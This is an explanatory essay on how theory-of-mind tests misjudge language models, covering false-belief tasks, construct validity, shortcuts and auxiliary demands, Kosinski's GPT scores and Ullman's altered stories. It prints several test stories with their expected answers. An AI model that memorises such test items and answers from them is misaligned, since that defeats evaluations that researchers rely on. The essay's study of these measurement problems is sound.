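# Right or Wrong for the Wrong Reasons: How Evaluations Misjudge Theory of Mind in Language Models

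## Theory of mind, its tests, and two ways a score can mislead

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others, and to use them to explain or predict what they do. For example, a person uses it when they see a colleague hurry back to an empty meeting room and conclude that she thinks her keys are there. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) traces the term to a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Much of the later research has been on children. *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) describes children's understanding as growing gradually, from basic desires to false beliefs.

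In the 2020s researchers began giving the same tests to large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some report scores at or above the human level, while others report that models make mistakes when even one detail of the story changes. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) attribute much of this disagreement to researchers meaning different things when they say that a model "has" theory of mind, and to tests that may be measuring something other than theory of mind.

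### The standard stories

Much of the evidence comes from false-belief tasks. In these tasks, the reader gets a story in which a character believes something the reader knows is false, then answers a question about that belief or about what the character will do.

In an unexpected-contents task, the false belief is about what a container holds. For example, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. She reads the label. When asked what Sam thinks is in the bag, the test-taker should answer chocolate. With children, experimenters often use a Smarties tube that turns out to hold a pencil, then ask what the child thought was inside before it was opened.

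In an unexpected-transfer task, someone moves an object while a character is away. For example, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The test question is where Sally will look for the chocolate when she comes back, and the correct answer is the basket. Wimmer and Perner devised a task of this kind in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified it two years later for use with autistic children. Four-year-olds tend to pass, while younger children tend to fail by pointing to the box.

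Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace the reason for testing false beliefs to Daniel Dennett and others who commented on the chimpanzee paper. If the chocolate is still in the basket and Sally walks in hungry, an observer who doesn't think about minds at all can predict that she will go to the basket, because that is where the chocolate is. Predictions based on Sally's belief differ from predictions based on the chocolate's location only when her belief is false. Researchers therefore designed the false-belief task to stop an animal or a child from getting the right answer without reasoning about minds.

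### What a score stands for

Theory of mind is a latent construct, an ability that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from answers. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the classic statement of the idea, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

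Not every test needs this kind of validity. If a block-moving test predicts good work, an employer has no reason to care what it measures. But a psychologist who claims that a test measures anxiety does have to care, because there is no agreed measure of anxiety to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at that news too. The psychologist then finds that the scores also correlate with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers (0.45), with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class, career aims or values. The near-zero correlations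 matter most here, because a measure of ambition should correlate with career aims.

Establishing construct validity means ruling out specific rival explanations for a passing score, and those rivals depend on who is taking the test. Developmental psychologists spent decades ruling out other ways a child might pass, but that work doesn't address the fact that a language model, unlike a four-year-old, may well have read thousands of discussions of Sally and Anne. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, therefore call for the slow method of animal and child research, in which investigators gather converging evidence and rule out alternatives such as associative learning one at a time. They do not recommend defaulting to the lowest-level explanation available, as Morgan's Canon does in animal psychology. They think that rule may lack justification,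 but that overlooking association altogether is equally bad.

### Two errors

According to Hu and colleagues, a test can overestimate theory of mind in a model that is *right for the wrong reasons* and underestimate it in one that is *wrong for the wrong reasons*.

| Answer | Ability present | Ability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Score is accurate | Right for the wrong reasons: score overestimates the ability |
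| Wrong | Wrong for the wrong reasons: score underestimates the ability | Score is accurate |

The table slightly oversimplifies. An adult with a working theory of mind can still answer a particular question without using it. That answer is not evidence of the ability, even though the adult has it, because an answer to any one item is evidence only if the ability produced it.

The phrase "right for the wrong reasons" was used in language processing before anyone applied it to theory of mind. McCoy and colleagues made it the title of a 2019 paper on models that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another by relying on surface features such as shared words. Hu and colleagues cite that paper for the same worry. In the simplest case, the test items are sloppy. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test regularly shares more words with the question than the wrong options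 do, a model can pick it on that basis alone. A rule like this, which gives correct answers without the tested ability, is called a shortcut.

Other shortcuts come from what a model has learned about the world, and cleaning up the wording will not remove them. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and leaves, and Sally moves it to the bedroom. The correct answer is that Anne will look in the kitchen, but a model that knew nothing about Anne would say the same if it knew that forks are usually kept in kitchens. Starting the fork in the bedroom and having Sally move it to the kitchen fixes this, but test designers have to think of a shortcut before they can block it.

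The second error arises because every test requires something besides the ability it targets. Hu and colleagues call these requirements auxiliary task demands, such as keeping track of a long text or several characters, understanding unfamiliar words, or knowing some physics. If a story depends on a bag being transparent, the reader has to connect transparency with seeing, and a model that fails to do so may get Sam's belief wrong without being confused about beliefs. Even presenting the story in print instead of with puppets adds a demand. A child watching a scene picks out details herself, but a text mentions only some details, and readers reasonably assume that those matter. If the text dwells on a label for long enough, readers will start to think the label is the point.

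Reducing one error tends to increase the other. To catch shortcuts, researchers write odder and more intricate stories, but these add auxiliary demands that make failures harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues recommend that test designers state a task's auxiliary demands and add control conditions to check whether a model can meet them. They also want researchers to measure how people do on the same items, since people sometimes get them wrong too.

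### The same trouble with children

Psychologists had encountered both errors long before, when testing children. Bloom and German argued for abandoning the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind, first because passing it also takes other abilities. The child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember where the chocolate was as well as where it is, and understand that the experimenter is asking where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. Beliefs are also usually true, so the child has to override a rule that works well in everyday life, that people go where the thing they want is.

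Three-year-olds also fail similar tasks in which no one has a false belief. In the false-photograph task, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the photograph shows. The screens task uses no photograph. An experimenter puts a marble in a box, then hides the box and a basket behind a screen. In front of the screen, the child watches another marble move from a second box to a second basket. The experimenter then asks where the marble behind the screen is. Older autistic children pass both tasks but still fail the false-belief task, so the false belief itself seems to be the obstacle for them. For typically developing three-year-olds, who fail all three tasks, the controls leave it largely unclear why they fail the false-belief task.

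Bloom and German's second reason was that there is more to theory of mind than passing the false-belief task. They describe a 1996 study by O'Neill in which two-year-olds saw a toy put on a high shelf and later had to ask a parent for help getting it. The children named the toy and gestured towards it more often when the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. They seem to have been sensitive to what the parent knew, though they were two years too young to pass the Sally-Anne version of the task. Three-year-olds and older autistic children also score alike on the false-belief task but are very different socially, which is evidence against treating the score as a measure of general theory-of-mind ability.

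Bloom and German wanted to keep the false-belief task. They thought that failure might mean little but that success was informative, and that a two-year-old or a chimpanzee that passed would be big news. This is sensible for two-year-olds and chimpanzees, who have few ways to pass without a theory of mind. But a language model is trained on much of what people have written, including what they have written about false-belief tasks, so when it passes, we still need to explain why.

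If young children fail false-belief tasks because of auxiliary demands, lowering those demands should let them pass. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) tested this in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*. Toddlers heard a picture-book story about Emma, who finds an apple in one container, moves it to another and goes out to play. Her brother then takes the apple away. Because the apple was gone, the children did not have to resist pointing to it. The story also included two practice questions, such as "Where is Emma's ball?", each with two pictures to choose between, so that the children got used to answering "where" questions by pointing. When asked where Emma would look for her apple, 25 of 32 toddlers pointed to the right container.

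As a group, the toddlers no longer passed after small changes to the task. With only one picture in each practice question, 19 of 32 were correct, not reliably better than guessing, although the older half still passed. When the brother left the apple in the other container, so the children knew where it was, only 7 of 32 were correct, reliably worse than guessing. Setoh and colleagues conclude that toddlers understand false beliefs and that the standard task fails to detect this. The rival view is that children's understanding of belief changes fundamentally at around four.

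The experiment shows how much a score can depend on things other than the ability, but it is weaker evidence that toddlers have the ability. Once the brother has carried the apple off, the container where Emma thinks it is is also the last place the child knew it to be, so a toddler could point there correctly without considering what Emma believes. Removing the auxiliary demand reintroduced a possible shortcut. Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017) questioned the interpretation in the same journal, in *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?* Scott, Setoh and Baillargeon answered in *Reply to Rubio-Fernández et al* that a child may lack one of the skills a task requires, or may have them all but be unable to manage them at once. Scott, Roby and Setoh (2020) reported a later success with two-and-a-half-year-olds in *2.5-year-olds succeed in identity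 and location elicited-response false-belief tasks*, but two of them were among the original three researchers. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* supports the general point about scores in a different way, by showing that younger children did as well as older ones once they no longer had to set aside what they themselves knew.

Researchers can also lower the demands by not asking the child a question. In anticipatory-looking tests, they record where a child looks just before a character acts. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked towards the place where a mistaken character would search. This and similar findings persuaded many psychologists that infants understand false beliefs. Critics replied that low-level features of the scenes could explain the looking, so the infants might have looked at the right place without understanding what the character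 believed.

FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists three attempts to replicate the 2007 result, all of which failed. In one of them, by Kampis and colleagues in 2021, only about half of the infants looked ahead to the character's next move even when predicting it didn't require understanding beliefs. If infants don't anticipate actions in this simpler case, where they look when beliefs do matter is very weak evidence of whether they understand belief.

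The latest large result comes from ManyBabies 2, a collaboration of many laboratories. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found in pilot studies that toddlers looked ahead to where a character was going. The main study then compared a character who knew something with one who did not, a simpler contrast than true versus false belief. The 703 adults looked differently in the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted. The abstract leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the competence or merely failed to show it. The paper was still under review in June 2025, according to Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. Other methods still produce positive results. Woo (2022),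 in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports evidence from 15-month-olds who watched two characters open boxes for a third, sometimes when the characters had not seen someone switch the contents. After forty years of work, researchers still have not settled when false-belief understanding begins in children, so a quick verdict on language models is unlikely.

### Matching the answer or matching the route

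Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models comes from leaving the ability vague, and they offer some notation to define it. A person observes an action, *A*, and infers the mental state behind it, *M*, by some mental process, *f*. A model given the same *A* produces its own answer, *M′*, by its own process, *f′*. Behaviour matching judges the model by whether *M* = *M′*, that is, whether it gives the answer that people give. Computation matching judges it by whether *f* = *f′*, that is, whether it gets there by the same kind of process. A stricter claim would be that the shared process is a theory in the proper sense, a model of how minds produce actions that the reasoner runs backwards from action to mind.

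They illustrate the difference with a program that cannot multiply and only looks up answers in a table. Each time it gets a problem wrong, someone adds that problem and its answer to the table, so its score climbs steadily. If people only asked about a limited range of numbers, the program would eventually match a competent human on every problem. It would then succeed by the standard of behaviour matching but fail by that of computation matching, because it still would not be multiplying. Training a model on its published failures can likewise raise its score without giving it the ability being tested.

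They make the point again with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal in front of a mirror. One that reaches for its own forehead, and not for the reflection, supposedly recognises itself. Suppose an engineer builds a robot that simply moves its arm to its forehead whenever there is a red dot in its sensory field. The robot passes, but only because the engineer exploited the test, so passing doesn't show that it recognises itself. Nor does it show that the test is invalid for children, since people may still pass by recognising themselves. Michal Kosinski posed the same apparent dilemma for language models when GPT-4 solved 75% of his false-belief tasks: either theory of mind has emerged in the models, or the tasks do not measure it in people. The robot example shows a third possibility, which is that a test can be valid for one kind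 of test-taker and invalid for another.

The choice between the two standards determines what counts as a success or an error. A strict behaviour matcher judges only the answers, so hardly considers it a fault for a model to be right for the wrong reasons. The one remaining worry is whether the model will keep agreeing with people on new stories. Sometimes that is the right worry. Someone deploying a chatbot where a misread intention could do harm needs it to respond well in every circumstance, and how it arrives at the response matters less. A strict behaviour matcher should also want the model to make the mistakes that people make, which a test with an answer key does not reward. A computation matcher needs to investigate further after seeing a high score, because two models with identical scores may compute their answers in entirely different ways.

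Hu and colleagues favour the computational view, partly because nobody could list all the behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They give the AGENT benchmark as an example of a better test. In AGENT, a model may learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, and then be tested on scenes where the character can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier. The same principle applies in scenes that look different, which makes the test hard to pass with a lookup table.

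Computation matching also has a gap, because nobody is sure what *f* is in people. They may use a theory, simulate by asking what they would do in the other person's place, or read mental states more or less directly off visible cues such as movement. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) adds views on which the brain has a specialised module for the purpose, and notes that several researchers want to get past the opposition between theory and simulation. Hu and colleagues grant that people may sometimes use lookup tables even for multiplication. A critic therefore cannot disqualify a model merely by showing that it used cues or had no explicit theory.

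A weaker requirement avoids this problem. If a model is working from what the character believes, its answers should change whenever the story changes that belief and stay the same when the story changes something irrelevant. Theory, simulation and good use of cues would all meet this requirement over a wide range of stories, but repeating the label on the bag would not. Experimenters can test for this without first settling how people work out what others believe.

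### How much one answer can tell

A little arithmetic shows why some test items are worth so much more than others. Take two candidate explanations of how a model answers questions about Sam and her bag. A *reasoner* works out what Sam believes. A *label-repeater* reports whatever the label says. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any result on the odds between them:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result for the reasoner ÷ probability of the result for the label-repeater)

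The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the table below every probability is invented, purely for illustration.

| Result | Reasoner | Label-repeater | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the standard story | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither (ratio 1) |
| Passes a true-belief control | 0.90 | 0.05 | The reasoner, 18 to 1 |
| Fails a harder item | 0.80 | 0.95 | The label-repeater, 1.19 to 1 |

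In the standard story, the label reads "chocolate" and Sam believes "chocolate", so both candidates nearly always pass. The ratio is therefore 1, and the odds do not change. More stories of the same type also have a ratio of 1, so even a near-perfect score on a benchmark with thousands of them would leave the odds unchanged.

A true-belief control is a minimally changed story in which the character has no reason to hold the false belief. For example, Sam looks into the bag before she reads the label, so she believes it holds popcorn. The reasoner usually gets this right and the label-repeater almost never does, so one pass raises the probability that the model is the reasoner from 50% to about 95%. A failure would have been nearly as informative, favoring the label-repeater by 9.5 to 1.

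For the harder item, suppose that the reasoner understands beliefs but lacks one piece of physical knowledge that the story depends on. It fails 80% of the time, while the label-repeater fails 95% of the time. A failure therefore moves even odds only to about 54% in favour of the label-repeater. Ten failures on such items would favour the label-repeater by about 5.6 to 1 if they were independent, but when the stories all depend on the same missing fact, ten failures are little more evidence than one. A pass would favour the reasoner by 4 to 1, because the reasoner passes 20% of the time and the label-repeater 5%. On this item, Bloom and German's view that success is worth more than failure holds.

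These ratios compare only two candidates. The 18 to 1 ratio favours the reasoner over a model that repeats labels. If the alternative were a model that had seen the control story in training and stored the answer, the same pass might again provide no evidence for the reasoner.

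## Kosinski's false-belief battery and the effect of added controls

Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford University, gave OpenAI's GPT-3-davinci-003 three versions of the same set of false-belief tasks. The model solved 93% of the tasks in the first version, 90% in the second and 20% in the third, the only one that counted true-belief controls towards the score. All the models in this history date from 2023 or earlier, so readers can learn about testing from their scores, but little about the models of 2026.

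### The 2023 preprint

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, started from the idea that theory of mind could appear in a language model without anyone building it in. Human writing is full of characters who believe different things, and a model would predict such writing better if it kept track of who believes what. The ability might therefore come as a by-product of training, as arithmetic and translation had.

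The standard stories might have been in the models' training data, so research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 20 new unexpected-contents tasks and 20 new unexpected-transfer tasks. One of these is the story of Sam and the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model completed three unfinished sentences after each story, and Kosinski reset it each time so that its earlier answers could not affect later ones.

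| Unfinished sentence | What it tests | davinci-003's next word |
|---|---|---|
| "She can clearly see that it is full of" | What is in the bag | popcorn (100%) |
| "She believes that the bag is full of" | Sam's belief | chocolate (99%) |
| "She loves eating" | Sam's belief, indirectly | chocolate (82%) |

The percentages are the probabilities the model gave to each word. The indirect sentence follows a remark that Sam is delighted to have found the bag. Kosinski added this sentence because he worried that the word "believes" might give the answer away, since people seldom mention a belief unless something is wrong with it.

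Each task also had a reversed version, in which the bag held chocolate and the label read "popcorn". A model had to get all six answers right to solve a task. Davinci-003, released in November 2022, solved every transfer task and 85% of the contents tasks. Davinci-002, released in January 2022, solved 70% overall, and models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none.

Kosinski compared these scores with those of children, placing davinci-002 level with seven-year-olds and davinci-003 level with nine-year-olds. He then revised the preprint to include GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and solved 95% of the tasks. The revision also took the children's scores from a meta-analysis of false-belief research instead of a single study, so the same score now corresponded to a younger age. Davinci-002 still solved 70% of the tasks but now matched six-year-olds, and davinci-003, at 90%,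 dropped from nine years old to seven. A score of 43% had been typical of five-year-olds in the first version and was typical of three-and-a-half-year-olds in the second.

### What each control excludes

Kosinski published the final version in the journal PNAS as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). It again had 40 tasks, but each now consisted of a false-belief story, three closely matched true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four. Each task therefore had eight stories and 16 prompts, and a model solved it only by answering all 16 correctly.

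The crudest shortcut these precautions must block is counting words. Sam's story contains "popcorn" and "chocolate" twice each, so counting doesn't favor either answer. In the preprint, Kosinski also shuffled the story's words 10,000 times and gave davinci-003 each jumble followed by the usual unfinished sentences. The model completed all three correctly about 3% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from picking between the two foods at random. With a jumbled transfer story, the rate was 11%. So the model was not answering just from which words were present. But shuffling also breaks up the phrase that identifies the label, so a model that only repeated the label would fail too.

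The reversed version catches a model that prefers one of the words, for instance because "chocolate" is a more likely thing to love eating. It does not catch a model that repeats the label, because Sam believes the new label too. It also misses a model that relies on word order, because both versions name the real contents first and the food Sam believes is inside second.

Most of the effect of the added controls comes from the true-belief controls. The table applies four simple rules to the question of what Sam believes. Its two true-belief rows illustrate the kind of change involved, but the wording is not Kosinski's.

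| Story | Sam believes | Always answer "chocolate" | Name the second food | Repeat the label | Assume Sam is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: popcorn inside, label "chocolate" | chocolate | right | right | right | right |
| Reversed: chocolate inside, label "popcorn" | popcorn | wrong | right | right | right |
| True belief: as the original, but Sam can see the popcorn | popcorn | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
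| True belief: as the original, but the label reads "popcorn" | popcorn | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

Correcting the label exposes a model that assumes every character in a story like this is mistaken, but a model that repeats the label still passes. Catching that model requires a story in which Sam knows about the popcorn despite the label, as in the controls with transparent containers that Kosinski mentions. A model that followed any of the four rules would fail at least one of these stories, and under the 16-prompt rule a model with one wrong answer fails the whole task.

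Kosinski argues that the controls also count against memorization as an explanation. Even if a model had read similar stories in training, it would need something like theory of mind to adapt the remembered answers to the controls and reversals. Pang and colleagues dispute this in their letter about the published study. They accept that the controls exclude simple rules, but they think a model could learn the patterns of such tasks by association, or that a developer could have trained it on them explicitly. They suspect explicit training because the newer models improved so suddenly, but this is weak evidence, since those models differed from the old ones in many other ways. They also make a more useful prediction, that a model trained on false-belief tasks should attribute false beliefs to characters who have none whenever a story has the familiar structure.

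### Following a belief sentence by sentence

In a separate analysis, Kosinski gave davinci-003 the story one sentence at a time and recorded how it would continue "She loves eating" at each point. After the opening sentence, about a bag filled with popcorn, popcorn was the more likely continuation. When the label was introduced, the two foods were about equally likely, at 50% each. Once the text stated that Sam could not see inside, chocolate rose to about 80% and popcorn fell to about 15%. When Sam then opened the bag in the story, popcorn rose to nearly 100%.

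Kosinski did the same with a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. He added an episode in which Mark moves the cat while John is still in the room and John puts it back. The model's probability that John would look in the basket rose to 80% when John put the cat there and fell to 10% when Mark moved it in front of him. It rose again when John returned the cat to the basket, and stayed up when Mark moved the cat in John's absence. A model that only named the last place where John had put the cat would have kept naming the basket.

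This is the best evidence in the preprint, because the answers changed when the character's belief should have changed. But Sam's change of mind is less impressive than John's. The text Kosinski added ends with the statement that the bag is full of popcorn, so the model could have continued with "popcorn" because it had just read the word. These were also two stories out of 40, and when he later scored all the tasks with true-belief controls, the same model failed four-fifths of them.

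Kosinski also gave weight to what davinci-003 wrote after the word he was scoring. After correctly saying that the bag contained popcorn, the model described Sam as confused by the label, which he took as a sign that it had anticipated her false belief. But it then wrote that she took the bag back to the store where she bought it, although in the story she has just found the bag and has never seen it before. The model may have been reproducing a familiar plot about a mislabelled product at least as much as it was tracking Sam's beliefs.

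### Where the seventy points went

In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75%. Older models solved none. Davinci-003 is the best model for tracing the effect of the changes, because Kosinski's 95% for GPT-4 came from an earlier release than his 75%.

| Version of the test | What davinci-003 had to get right | Tasks solved |
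|---|---|---|
| First preprint | A false-belief story and its reversal | 93% |
| Revised preprint | The same | 90% |
| Published study, leaving out the controls | A corrected false-belief story and its reversal | 60% |
| Published study, full rule | The same, plus three controls and their reversals | 20% |

Kosinski attributes the whole fall from 90% to 20% to the true-belief controls, but his supplementary results do not support this. After the false-belief stories were corrected on reviewers' recommendation, davinci-003 solved only 60% of them, even without counting the controls. The corrections therefore account for 30 of the 70 points lost.

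The remaining 40 points are hard to interpret because the controls made the test longer as well as better. If a model answers each prompt correctly with probability *p*, and its answers are independent, it solves a task with probability *p*¹⁶.

| Accuracy on each prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 98% | 72% |
| 99% | 85% |

On this assumption, ChatGPT-4's task score of 75% corresponds to about 98% accuracy on single prompts, and davinci-003's 20% to about 90%. Davinci-003 therefore seems much less capable when scored by task than when scored by single prompt.

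Real mistakes are not independent, and the task score depends heavily on how they cluster. The full battery has 640 prompts, so a model that gets 95% of its answers right makes 32 mistakes. If all 32 fall in two tasks, the model solves the other 38 tasks and scores 95%. If each falls in a different task, it solves only eight and scores 20%.

The same arithmetic applies to the fall from 60% to 20%. Each task has four pairs of stories, of which one is a false-belief story and its reversal and the other three are controls. If davinci-003 had a 60% chance of solving each pair, independently of the others, it would have solved 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the tasks. It did slightly better than this, so the fall could have occurred even if the controls were no harder for it than the false-belief stories. The fall therefore does not by itself show that davinci-003 was using a shortcut. Showing that would require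 knowing whether its mistakes were mainly on the controls. Better evidence comes from Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, who changed two of Kosinski's stories so that the character should no longer be mistaken and found that davinci-003 still predicted false beliefs.

However, a model that only repeated labels would have solved none of the tasks that had a control like the transparent bag, and davinci-003 solved eight. ChatGPT-4 solved 30, which no single rule of the kind in the earlier table can explain. Random guessing between two words would solve about one task in 65,000. The controls make these simpler explanations much less plausible for ChatGPT-4 than they were for any model in the preprint, though they do not prove that it was reasoning about beliefs.

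Auxiliary task demands also lower scores more under a strict rule. Kosinski compares the transparent containers to an intelligence-test question that poor children got wrong because they did not know what a regatta was. A model that understands belief but not transparency would fail every task with a transparent container, even if it got the other prompts right. Reporting the accuracy on each kind of story alongside the all-or-nothing score would show where this happened.

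Scores on the contents tasks and the transfer tasks correlated at 0.98 across the 11 models, which Kosinski takes as a sign that one factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives both. But the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language tests would rank them in much the same order. The correlation is good evidence that the battery measures something consistently. To show that it measures theory of mind, one would need its scores to correlate less well with reading comprehension or general language skill, just as Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test had to be distinguishable from a test of ambition.

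### The comparison with six-year-olds

The published study compares ChatGPT-4's score of 75% to the performance of six-year-olds. The children's figure is an average from a meta-analysis of 178 studies, and those children did not face the 16-prompt rule. Kosinski had already noted in the preprint that the models had to solve several variants of a task, while children did not. The models also had no toys or pictures to help them, and they had to produce an answer where a child could often say yes or no.

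A child who gets each question right 75% of the time, with independent answers, would solve 1% of tasks under the 16-prompt rule. Real six-year-olds are surely less erratic, since a child who understands the story will tend to get all its questions right, but there is no reason to expect them to score 75% under that rule either. They might also have trouble with the controls. Kosinski cites a 2023 paper by Huemer and colleagues on an error that four- to six-year-olds make when a character's belief is *true*.

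The scoring therefore understates ChatGPT-4's performance relative to the children's. But the model may have read about such tasks, which the children had not, and this may inflate its score. These data don't show which effect is larger, so "the level of a six-year-old" means only that two percentages from different tests were about the same. A direct comparison would give both groups the same test. A Leiden University thesis chapter, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, describes such a study with 11 models and children aged seven to ten.

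### Kosinski's dilemma

Kosinski first argued in the 2023 preprint that either the models have theory of mind or the tasks do not measure it in people. If the models had passed without theory of mind, he argued, they must have exploited unknown regularities in language. He called this possibility "quite extraordinary" and thought it would mean re-examining decades of research on people.

The regularities were less extraordinary than Kosinski expected. They include repeating the label and assuming that a character in this sort of story must be wrong. Doubting the human tests was not a drastic step either, since many psychologists already did. Bloom and German had argued against relying on the false-belief task in 2000, and Fabricius and colleagues asked in the title of a 2010 paper, which Kosinski later cited, whether five-year-olds understand belief.

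Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejects the choice. He denies that the models had passed, because they failed on his altered stories. He expects later models to pass both the classic tasks and variations on them, but argues that even then one could trust the tests for people and doubt them for machines. We judge what is going on in someone's mind by what we know about how their behaviour comes about, as well as by the behaviour itself. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who tells you to have a nice day, but not to ignore a recording that a sensor sets off when you walk past. Children get vastly less input than language models, and we have reason to think that the two work differently inside, so the same answer can mean different things.

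This seems logically right, and the robot that passes the mirror test is an example. Kosinski's dilemma depends on the assumption that a test valid for people must be valid for everything that can take it, and he doesn't argue for it.

But the reply shows only that one *may* doubt a model that passes. We can dismiss the robot's success because we know an engineer built in the right movement. The amount of text a model has read, and the way it is built, are reasons to suspect that it too has a shortcut, but they do not show that it has one. Ullman also wants researchers to start from a strong presumption against theory of mind in machines, and he declines to supply a systematic set of test stories because a model could train on it. Each position is reasonable, but someone who held both and looked only at scores might never change their mind, however well a model did. A sceptic needs to say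 what result would count as evidence of theory of mind. Pang and colleagues suggest tasks that differ from the published literature in their whole pattern, not just in their names and objects. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, look instead for a coherent causal model linking mental states to behaviour, and argue that the usual benchmarks do not test for one.

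By 2024 Kosinski had taken a more modest position. He writes that memory, chance and unknown language patterns probably explain some of the correct answers, and that tracking mental states may explain others. To argue that a machine could in principle have theory of mind, he uses John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. Kosinski agrees that the man understands nothing, but compares him to a single neuron. He imagines a network that starts with one such room and grows, first into something like a language model and finally into a perfect working replica of a Chinese speaker's brain. He reasons that the replica would have theory of mind and the single room would not, so the ability must appear somewhere in between. He leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

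The replica deserves credit because it copies how the brain works as well as its output. The thought experiment therefore supports computation matching, but it doesn't show that passing a false-belief task is enough. Kosinski even allows that theory of mind might emerge only after a network can handle such tasks. If it does, some networks pass the tasks without having theory of mind, as Ullman said could happen.

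In PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), Kosinski goes further, arguing that reasoning, personality and emotion all shape what people write, so a model that predicts their next word "must model these processes". This explains why theory of mind could arise from training on text. "Must" is too strong, because GPT-1 and GPT-2 also learned to predict the next word but solved none of his tasks.

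## The transparent bag and other small changes to the story

In one of Ullman's altered versions of Kosinski's stories, Sam's bag of popcorn is clear plastic. She can see the popcorn, so the "chocolate" label should not mislead her. GPT-3.5 still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 95%.

Ullman wrote four variations of Sam's story and four of the one about the cat that Mark moves while John is out. He tested the model that had scored best in Kosinski's first preprint. After each story, the model completed two sentences. One was directly about a belief, and the other was about what Sam loves eating or where someone will look, which indirectly tested the belief. The table gives the model's probability for the answer that Ullman counted as wrong.

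| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Direct question | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam about the popcorn | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94% | 90% |
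| The cat sits *on* the containers, not in them | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

Before Sam comes into the room, her friend tells her that the bag holds popcorn and that she should ignore the label. The story adds that Sam believes her friend. With the transparent containers, the model still made the mistake when Ullman had John look carefully around the room. It also answered incorrectly with ordinary containers when the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

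The model's answer about Mark counts most against it. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so anyone keeping track of what the two men know should find the question about him at least as easy as the one about John. The story also adds no plastic, phone call or friend that could mislead the model. Ullman suggests that a model trained on many Sally-Anne stories might have learned that people in them look where the object isn't, and would then give the same answer for both men.

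Some of the other stories are less clear. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to believe it holds either food, so there is no correct completion to compare the model's answer with, though the 98% suggests that the label determined it. The story with the phone call still ends with the original sentence that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which conflicts with Mark having just told him. A reader could resolve the conflict either way. Even the story about Mark now says that both men don't know what happened in their absence, which a hasty reader might take to include the move.

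The transparent bag is the only story in which the model answered the indirect question correctly. After "She loves eating", it gave popcorn 58% and chocolate 36%. In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman had reported a wrong answer here too. He later traced it to a typo, an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which had raised chocolate to 53%. An answer so close to even is weak evidence in either direction. The 95% on the direct question is far less likely to be due to a typo, but a model with a consistent representation of what Sam believed should have answered both questions the same way.

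### One failure against many successes

Ullman thinks it would be a mistake to discount the model's failures on a few odd stories by averaging them with its results on Kosinski's originals, nearly all of which it had solved. A machine that correctly answered 100 problems like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but failed on 213 × 261 would average above 99%. Yet it would probably have memorised the small products, because a general method of multiplying would work on larger numbers too.

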